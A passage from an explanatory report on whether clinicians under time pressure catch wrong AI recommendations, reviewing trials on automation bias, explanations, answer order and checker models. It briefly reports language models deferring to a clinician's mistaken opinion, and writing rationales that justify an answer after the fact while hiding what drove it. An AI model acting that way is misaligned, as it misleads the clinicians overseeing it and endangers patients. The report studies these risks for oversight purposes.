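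The physicians chose when to use the scribe, and used it more often for younger and less seriously ill patients. Preiksaitis and colleagues adjusted for this and found little sign in several further checks that easier cases explained the time saved. Physicians used the scribe for only 18% of visits, so the department saved much less than 24 minutes per shift.

The Stanford study and the study of 14 emergency departments seem to conflict, but they measured different things. The Stanford figure includes time spent writing the note, while the emergency department study counted only time spent after the first draft. The Stanford study also stopped timing after five seconds without activity, compared with a minute in the other study, which may help explain why a typical note took under four minutes at Stanford and about 19 in the emergency departments. Both results could be right if AI reduces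 the time clinicians spend writing notes but not the time they spend checking them.

Clinicians in a crowded clinic may spend less time on documentation, which would leave less time to save. The Stanford reduction was about 28% of documentation time. If a clinical officer spends one minute writing up a visit, the same proportion would save her 17 seconds, less than a fifth of the time needed for a 1.5-minute review.

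Decision support can also save time. One obstetrician in the study by Lawton and colleagues thought that having the statistics in front of her would speed up her clinic "quite a lot", because she wouldn't have to check guidelines. But a diabetes doctor who got a surprising recommendation said that in real life he would have taken extra time to go through the guidelines. So the tool may save time when its output is what the doctor expected but add time when the output is surprising, which is when review matters most.

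Little evidence exists on what clinicians do with the time they save. In the Stanford results, time on documentation during the shift fell by 72.6 seconds per patient, but total time in the electronic record fell by only 56.6 seconds, so physicians seem to have spent about 16 of the saved seconds on other work in the record. Nine of those went to extra documentation after the shift, which leaves about seven for everything else, including any closer look at the patient's results. The estimates are too uncertain to rely on such a small difference, but they provide no evidence that physicians spent most of the saved time examining records.

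Clinicians may have given some of that time to patients. In the 14 departments, 82.0% of patients gave clinicians the top rating for taking the time to listen when the clinicians used the scribe, compared with 76.6% when they didn't. Clinicians who listen more attentively could learn facts that the software lacks, though the study did not test this.

Time can also go to other patients, as it did in the Bangladeshi eye clinic. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) calls the effort of confirming, acknowledging or rejecting AI recommendations "verification work" and notes that productivity measures rarely include it. Modi advises hospitals to put some of their gains from AI back into staffing and training, but this is an opinion piece and doesn't show what hospitals actually do.

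The queue example suggests why managers might not follow it. If software saved 30 seconds per patient in the clinic with ten arrivals an hour, the average wait would fall from 25 minutes to 13.5, or the clinic could see at least one more patient an hour without longer waits. Patients and managers would notice either change within days, but spending the 30 seconds on review would make a difference only when the clinician caught an error.

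## Whether clinicians under pressure catch wrong recommendations

A thirty-second review helps a patient only if the clinician notices a mistake in that time. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting errors in the software's advice and counting how many the clinicians correct. Most studies use written cases so that no real patient is at risk.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate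 errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians who received unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a likely range of 8.3 to 19.7. Physicians with unaltered advice also ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the errors.

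These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted gap in those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it wasn't enough. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 physicians and a newer model. Accuracy ratings beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points, so trained physicians evidently still had room to improve.

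The Pakistani trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from the second group missing out on good advice rather than from the bad advice it received. An earlier American experiment by Jabbour and co-authors did include clinicians working without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 572 clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. They were right 73.0% of the time on their own, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

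### Errors in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues asked 20 American primary care physicians to edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that four of the 18 drafts contained errors. One misspelt a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

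In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians each reviewed four drafts containing errors. They missed two-thirds of the errors on average, so about 53 of the 80 drafts went out uncorrected. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five caught the one about the child. One physician corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each bad draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as proof of review would wrongly count those physicians as having reviewed the drafts properly. Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

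No physicians in this study answered the same messages without a draft, so some might have missed the ketoacidosis even without one. This is a less convincing explanation for the misspelt drug, because a physician writing her own reply would not have someone else's typing error to overlook.

### Right answers that turn wrong

Researchers need to know what a clinician would have decided alone to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with a real AI's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

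One kind of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. Suppose the true figure is 15%. An expert first says 20%, which counts as right. The AI estimates 40%, and in the second round she says 35%. This counts as automation bias, because she changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. If she had said 30% the first time, it would not count, since she was already wrong.

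Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment further, so the two papers are one piece of evidence. They also measured how far the AI's estimate pulled each expert:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

A score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its figure. The expert who moved from 20% to 35% when the AI's figure was 40% would score 15 / (5 + 15), or 0.75.

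| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that turned wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average error on all images without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error on all images with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Wrong advice overturned a right answer in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, and good advice corrected a wrong answer in 29. The countdown had no detectable effect on how often this automation bias occurred, but with so few cases, an increase or decrease of about four percentage points could have gone undetected.

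Rosbach and colleagues conclude from the larger errors under pressure that pressure made the bias more severe. This is possible, but the 19 cases in each condition varied so widely that chance could easily have produced the difference. The rise in reliance is better supported, since it held across all the images and was statistically significant. That reliance was not entirely harmful, because hurried experts with the AI came closer to the truth on average than unhurried experts without it.

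The 7% rate is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the experts accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. However, nobody repeated the task without AI. Experts often disagree about these estimates, and some of the 38 may have changed their minds over two weeks even without the AI's influence.

The measure also leaves out cases where the expert and the AI were both wrong. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) examines these cases in the same experiment. The AI's wrong estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the expert's final answer when it was close to the expert's own estimate and erred in the same direction, compared with 0.43 when the two estimates were far apart. Experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own, at 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24. This confirmation bias seemed slightly weaker under the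 countdown.

### When pressure reduces reliance

Studies outside medicine mostly find that hurried people rely more on automation. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found this in a simulated drone task, where the extra reliance improved performance when the automation was highly reliable.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then decided again. They changed their answers for 17.7% of pairs after two seconds and 14.8% after ten. They were not significantly more likely to accept the system's errors when hurried, although its wrong answers cut their accuracy by 44% after two seconds and 31% after ten. The system made only two errors in each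 condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had members of the public prescribe medicines for imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure over-relied more on the AI when its advice came before their own answer. In a smaller experiment, people who had worked against a timer behaved much the same after the timer disappeared. If clinicians do this too, they may not return to careful review when a rush ends.

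The clearest evidence that pressure can reduce reliance comes from *Decision aid reliance*, an experiment with 403 students. The researchers varied the pressure to perform and gave the students an aid that was right between 50% and 90% of the time. Reliance rose with pressure to a peak, then could fall as pressure increased further. A theory linking reliance to arousal best explained this pattern at most levels of the aid's reliability. Perhaps moderate stress makes people look for help, while extreme stress makes help harder to use. However, the students were under pressure to perform well, which is different from having too little time.

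Timing may explain some of the other conflicting results. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others on people who answered before seeing the AI's advice. Time pressure could raise or lower their reliance on it, depending on the task and when the pressure began. Reading advice takes time, so a hurried person can save time by ignoring it if they have already decided, or by accepting it if they haven't.

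Both could happen in the Nairobi clinic. A clinical officer who has already decided that a patient has a cold might ignore correct advice about pneumonia, and one who is unsure might accept wrong advice about the dose. Reliance on the AI falls in the first case and rises in the second, but neither officer examines the basis for the advice.

Time pressure also makes people worse at visual search. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure. Most of the additional errors were missed targets rather than false alarms.

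### Four errors in a working week

Suppose a clinician gets 40 recommendations a day, five days a week, and 2% of them are wrong. She then gets 200 a week, including four wrong ones. The table shows how many of the four she misses at three detection rates. The last column assumes she spends 1.5 minutes on every recommendation, or five hours a week.

| Errors she detects | Caught per week | Missed per week | Missed in 48 working weeks | Review time per error caught |
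|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.8 | 38 | 94 minutes |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 96 | 150 minutes |
| 20% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 154 | 375 minutes |

The physicians who edited patient messages caught about a third of the errors. At that rate, the clinician would miss 128 errors in a year. Many would be harmless, such as prescribing an antibiotic to a child who would have recovered without it, but she can't tell in advance which ones will cause harm.

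When only 2% of recommendations are wrong, it is hard for a clinician to stay alert, and she gets little feedback on how well she is checking. She remembers the errors she catches, but a visit with a missed error looks like any other unless the patient comes back. In the message study, four of the 18 drafts were wrong, about eleven times that rate, and the researchers still suspected that a run of mostly correct drafts had made the physicians less vigilant.

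A clinician who tries harder to find errors will also sometimes reject good advice. Suppose she catches two of the week's four errors but wrongly rejects 5% of the 196 correct recommendations, or about ten. If each of those rejections leads to a wrong decision, the clinic makes about 12 wrong decisions that week, compared with four if she had accepted everything. If she catches half the errors, her review does more harm than good once she wrongly rejects more than two correct recommendations a week.

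In the face-matching experiment, the system was right for 92.3% of pairs and participants knew it, but their final answers were right only 78.9% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the system gave.

The comparison is harsh on clinicians, though, because people matching faces had no information that the system lacked, while the clinical officer can ask about the rash. Many rejections of good advice also lead to another acceptable treatment, so not all of them are errors. The officer's review is most likely to help when she rejects a recommendation because of a specific fact about the patient, and least likely to help when she rejects it only because it seems odd.

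### Experience and loss of skill

Inexperienced clinicians seem easier to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment that tested 27 radiologists on 50 images. The supposed AI was right on all of the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
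|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were good. The difference became large only when the AI was wrong, and even very experienced radiologists were then wrong on more than half of the images. A manager who looked only at ordinary cases might therefore conclude that a junior with AI is as safe as a senior colleague.

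In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under five years to more than 15. Only two of the 28 participants had under five years' experience, so this is weak evidence about beginners. Rosbach and colleagues also warn that experienced clinicians may underuse good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, adds that non-specialists, like junior trainees, agree more often with wrong AI output. That matters in understaffed clinics, where the reviewer is often a generalist or a clinical officer.

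Confidence may matter as well as experience. When the face-matching system was wrong, participants switched to its answer in 33% of the trials where they had been guessing, but in only 6.7% of those where they had felt sure. A clinician who works alone and often sees unfamiliar problems may be guessing more often.

Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills clinicians need to review its recommendations. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a 2025 study of how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22% of those they performed without AI afterwards. If the patients were similar, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

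A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall in adenoma detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. If doctors chose when to use the AI, the colonoscopies they did without it may have differed from the earlier ones. The study also measured how well doctors found adenomas unaided, which is a different task from noticing that software is wrong.

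Still, the result matters because a clinician who finds less on her own has less to compare with the software's answer. The same article raises the concern that trainees who follow AI from the start may never develop the skill. The colonoscopy figures can't be used to test this, since those doctors had learned to work without AI. The concern is most serious for a new clinical officer with no senior colleague to teach her.

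### From written cases to crowded clinics

Experiments contain far more errors than a clinic would tolerate. The advice was wrong for half of the cases in the Pakistani group with planted errors, 30% of the later mammograms and 22% of the patient messages. Researchers need frequent errors to measure how often a few dozen participants catch them. But frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, so clinicians may catch a smaller share when errors are rare.

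Mistakes on written cases don't harm patients either. A physician might check a draft more carefully if a real child with ketoacidosis were waiting for the reply. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have been less diligent than at work and did not have the patients' clinical background. In this respect, the experiments may underestimate how many errors clinicians catch.

Written cases also give clinicians different information than consultations do. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of such diagnostic support used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than consultations that unfold as the doctor asks questions. A written version of the Nairobi visit would probably mention the rash after penicillin, so the physician would only have to connect it with amoxicillin. In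 the clinic, she has to think to ask about it, but she can also see the child.

None of these experiments varied real workload. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, slightly more than the median visit in the Kenyan trial, but they had no patient to examine and no other patients waiting. The pathologists had a ten-second countdown for each image. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a laboratory usually comes from the number of specimens rather than a timer, and that tiredness and mood also affect people at work. A countdown also can't reproduce the effects of seeing 40 patients in a day or being interrupted while writing a prescription. These conditions seem more likely to reduce detection of wrong recommendations than to improve it, but the experiments didn't measure by how much.

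*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. If the clinician with 200 recommendations a week accepted wrong ones at the same rate, she would miss one of her four errors. Her task may be harder, because a clinician who doubts the computer's label can check the tracing, while nothing on the screen will settle whether a feverish child has pneumonia or malaria. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check.

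## Which information and tools make review quicker and better

Software can make its recommendations easier to check by showing the relevant facts, but this helps only if checking takes less work than solving the problem from scratch. A clinician who has to retake a child's history, repeat the examination and look up the dose has saved no work. If twenty people are waiting, she will probably ignore the recommendation or accept it unchecked.

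### When checking is cheaper than starting again

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this principle with mazes. Online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI chose. Others also saw its route highlighted, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

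In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers, because following a line is much quicker than searching a whole maze. In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when right answers earned more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people choose whether to over-rely by weighing the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

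If that is right, telling an overloaded clinician to be more careful will change little, but making each check quicker may change a lot. The clinician who catches half of the four errors in her 200 weekly recommendations would spend 50 minutes of review per error caught, instead of 150, if each check took half a minute and she still caught as many errors.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer. They list 29 tests of AI explanations from other researchers' experiments. In five of these, the explanation allowed verification, for example by showing a route through a maze or a Wikipedia passage that answers a factual question. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 tests, one of which concerned sepsis treatment, showed such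 a gain that was clearly due to the explanation. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, so the difference between the two groups may be less clear than these counts suggest.

They count medicine among the fields where explanations usually don't allow verification, but some parts of a prescription are much easier to verify than others. The clinician can check a dose in seconds by multiplying the child's weight by the guideline's dose per kilogram, but she can't use a similar calculation to check whether the child has pneumonia.

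### Two meanings of "basis"

The basis of a recommendation includes the method that produced it and the evidence for it. With a fixed rule, the two are nearly the same. For example, if the software warns about two drugs because a rule lists them as a dangerous pair, a clinician who sees the rule sees both the method and the evidence.

A language model's written rationale can differ from the real basis for its recommendation. The model computes its answer from billions of numbers, in a process no clinician could follow, and generates the rationale the same way. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such a rationale can justify a decision after the fact and leave out the information that drove it. For example, a model might suggest pneumonia because a nurse had already typed "pneumonia?" in the notes, then write a rationale about the breathing rate.

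The clinician can check the evidence for a recommendation without knowing how the model works. If the child weighs 12 kilograms, has pneumonia and has never reacted to penicillin, and the guideline recommends the prescribed dose, the prescription is sound even if the model reached it through faulty reasoning. Fok and Weld therefore consider it largely irrelevant to a single decision whether an explanation reflects how the model actually works. They think explanations that do so may be more useful to developers and auditors, who look for faults in a model or predict how it will perform on new cases. FDA's list of recommended information covers both the evidence and the model's workings, but a clinician with half a minute mainly needs the evidence.

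A well-written explanation can also persuade a clinician without helping her check the recommendation. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

### A half-minute check of one prescription

The table shows what a panel could display beside a recommendation to give the child in Nairobi 480 milligrams of amoxicillin twice a day. The figures illustrate the layout and are not treatment advice.

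| On the screen | For the child with the cough |
|---|---|
| Data used | Age 2 years. Weight 12 kg, today. 48 breaths a minute, counted once. Temperature 38.7 °C. |
| What is missing | Penicillin allergy: not recorded. Malaria test: none today. |
| Guideline passage | Cough with 40 or more breaths a minute at this age: treat as pneumonia. Amoxicillin 40 mg per kg, twice a day. |
| Main reason not to give it | Earlier allergic reaction to penicillin. |
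| What would change the advice | Under 40 breaths when calm: probably no antibiotic. Cannot drink, or very drowsy: refer now. |

This is about 85 words long and takes a little over 20 seconds to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute, which leaves time for one short question. The clinician can check that 12 kilograms is plausible for the boy in front of her and that 12 times 40 is 480. She notices that someone counted his breaths only once, and remembers that he was crying. She asks the mother about penicillin and learns about the rash.

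A clinician can find these problems in half a minute but needs more time to solve them. Counting the patient's breaths again takes a full minute, and choosing another drug may take longer.

The last row is included because people are slow to give weight to evidence against an AI's answer. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. They saw how each patient responded, which was enough to show that the classification was wrong, but they struggled to learn this. Naming the contrary finding in advance might help a clinician look for it, though that is a guess.

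A longer panel would not necessarily be safer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that overloaded users tend either to trust the AI automatically or to stop using it. It also reports that experts can often decide from the raw data, while novices want the medical concepts explained. A paediatrician might need only the first two rows of the table, but a new clinical officer might need all five.

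### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The trial in which a biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy also tested explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports 457 randomised clinicians, fewer than the 572 in the news report. About half also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the AI relied on.

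The biased AI lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with heatmaps and 11.3 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if heatmaps reduced the harm by 7.2 points, the most favourable estimate compatible with the data, more than a third of it would remain. When working normally, the AI raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap could highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. A clinician could have read the X-ray herself in the time it took to catch this error, which required noticing that the marked area was bone, realising that thin bones indicate age, and concluding that the AI was using age to predict pneumonia.

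Written explanations have done better on average. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it was wrong in a fifth to a third of these cases.

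| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results overall, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained mistakes, they still followed the diagnosis 94% of the time, so they don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely. The reasoning averaged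 189 words, which would take about 47 seconds to read.

The result for the list is surprising because FDA's earlier guidance treated a single answer as the riskier format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop thinking of other options because a list of five looks complete. However, the AI was wrong on different cases in each format, so the comparison is inexact.

Quoting an AI's sources alongside its answer should make the evidence easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with the textbook and guideline passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong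 answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer in the passages kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one passage supported the AI kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI convincing may have read the passages more generously. Still, those who gave up the right answer had read and judged the evidence, as independent review requires, and were misled.

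Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without proving the answer. For example, a passage stating that amoxicillin treats pneumonia does not show that a particular child has pneumonia. They suggest testing software that shows whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, and that warns the user when its search found little.

Two other studies report benefits from explanations, but neither shows whether clinicians rejected more of the AI's wrong answers. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists who saw explanations scored 83.8% on chest X-rays, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a rise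 from 79.9% to 82.7% among 76 dermatologists, although 20 of them did worse with explanations.

Much of the remaining evidence concerns trust. Four of the seven imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* linked explanations to greater trust, but greater trust is useful only when the AI is right. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer scans, found that the explanation closest to clinical reasoning was trusted most. A simpler one, which let radiologists check individual lesions, was better at exposing local errors. A hospital that chose between them by satisfaction survey could therefore pick the one that is worse at exposing these errors.

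Clinicians who reject too much good AI advice can still help patients by accepting more of it. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, doctors who received highly accurate advice without explanations still misjudged 29% of cases. Their comments suggest they wanted an explanation when the software's advice differed from their own judgment, but the study mocked one up without testing it.

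### Who answers first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI answers first. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, then saw the AI's opinion and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs.

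| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Time per case, without physicians who departed from the instructions | 631 seconds | 723 seconds |

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a preprint, reports a trial in which one group of physicians saw the AI's opinion before answering and a second group answered first. The second group scored 75% on its first answers, using only ordinary references. The difference between the two orders was too small to rule out chance, but the AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When physicians answered first, seeing the AI's opinion improved their scores on those decisions in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show which order helps physicians catch more of them.

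Seeing a wrong suggestion early may lead a clinician to adopt it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong live suggestion in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% among physicians who never saw the suggestion, but the difference could be due to chance.

If the clinician answers first, she may influence the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's opinion. But in a sample of 58 cases, its diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when the physician answered first and 3% when the AI did. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

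Some newer models resist this better. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 model configurations 61 published cases with reasoning from an imagined clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. On average, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Lopez and colleagues also tried telling three models that the clinician was unsure, and this recovered the lost accuracy in all three. A simpler safeguard would be to send the model only the patient's findings and store its answer before adding the clinician's opinion.

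Software can also require the clinician to commit to an answer before it shows its own. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such steps made people rely less on both wrong and right advice. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so satisfaction is a poor guide to performance here too.

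Committing first also takes time. In the Everett trial, the physician-first group took 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. Among physicians who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. At 92 seconds per patient, a clinician who sees forty patients a day would spend an extra 61 minutes. Tapping once on a likely diagnosis would be much faster, but a hurried clinician might tap anything to open the panel. A clinic could require the step only for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as choosing an insulin dose.

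### Reviewing fewer recommendations

Other tools are meant to direct clinicians to the recommendations that most need their attention, using a confidence score or a simpler signal such as the traffic-light display in Kenya. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises research by Pranav Rajpurkar which suggests that such signals matter. In a study of 227 radiologists, AI help did not improve performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. It worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

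This fails when the AI gives a wrong recommendation a high confidence score. A score computed from the electronic record can't reflect the rash noted on the paper card, so the panel could show high confidence in amoxicillin for a child who must not have it. The clinician would then look less closely at the prescription she most needed to check.

Software can also abstain, giving no recommendation and referring the case to a person. Bokov and colleagues cite evidence that this can make diagnosis from medical text more reliable. But it may leave clinicians with many cases to decide unaided. In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues found that the software rated its sources sufficient for only 45.5% of one large set of questions. If software in a clinic abstained on the rest, a clinician with forty patients a day would get no advice for about 22 of them. A hospital can refer those patients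 to a specialist, but if a clinical officer works alone, the software can only refer them back to that officer. Abstention also depends on the software detecting the cases it handles poorly. If it misses one, a wrong recommendation will look like one that doesn't need checking.

A third option is to have a second model check the first. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested this on answers about European heart guidelines. The second model agreed that 234 of 284 claims were false, all of which the first checker had caught and people had verified as false. It disputed 11 of 300 claims that the first checker had accepted. Each judgement cost less than a cent.

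If those rates held for treatment advice, the checker would flag about three of the week's four errors and about seven of the 196 correct recommendations. Reviewing these at 1.5 minutes each would take the clinician about 16 minutes a week instead of five hours. This estimate is optimistic because the 284 false claims were ones that another model had already caught. She would still have to recognise the errors among the flagged cases.

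A less selective checker would create work for clinicians. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a model labelled 44% of 120 clinical answers unsafe, while most of the reviewing clinicians considered only eight (6.7%) unsafe. The model caught all eight but also raised about 45 false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests models that check citations, finds that they are useful mainly where errors are common or where a person filters out the false alarms. In a clinic where 2% of recommendations are wrong, the overloaded clinician would have to do that filtering.

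The miss rates of two checks multiply only if their errors are independent. Suppose one of the week's four errors comes from the missing allergy. A second model that reads the same record will miss that error too, however capable it is. The two models may also share a gap in their training. In 44 cases in the cardiology study, the system did harm by correcting a claim that its first checker had flagged. A second model would have prevented the harm in 20 of those cases by not flagging the claim, but it would have flagged the other 24 claims too.

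Running one model many times has the same limit. Lopez and colleagues kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. The models had repeated 32.1% of a misguided clinician's potentially fatal suggestions, and this filter cut that share to 5.3%. More runs would not remove the rest, because the models repeated them consistently. When an error comes from a missing fact, the useful second check is by someone who can ask the mother for that fact.

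### Slow connections, paper cards and missing tests

Working conditions in poor facilities can use up the half-minute before the check begins. A panel that takes 15 seconds to load leaves only half that time for the check. Plain text needs very little data, so the 85-word panel suits a weak connection better than a heatmap. Teams of models are a worse fit. In a large comparison cited by Bokov and colleagues, they more than doubled the waiting time and improved accuracy only moderately.

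When clinicians share a computer, one may open the panel while a colleague's patient is still on the screen, so the panel should show the child's name and age beside the dose. A clinician who has to wait for the computer may write her notes after the visit, and the advice then appears too late to ask the mother about penicillin.

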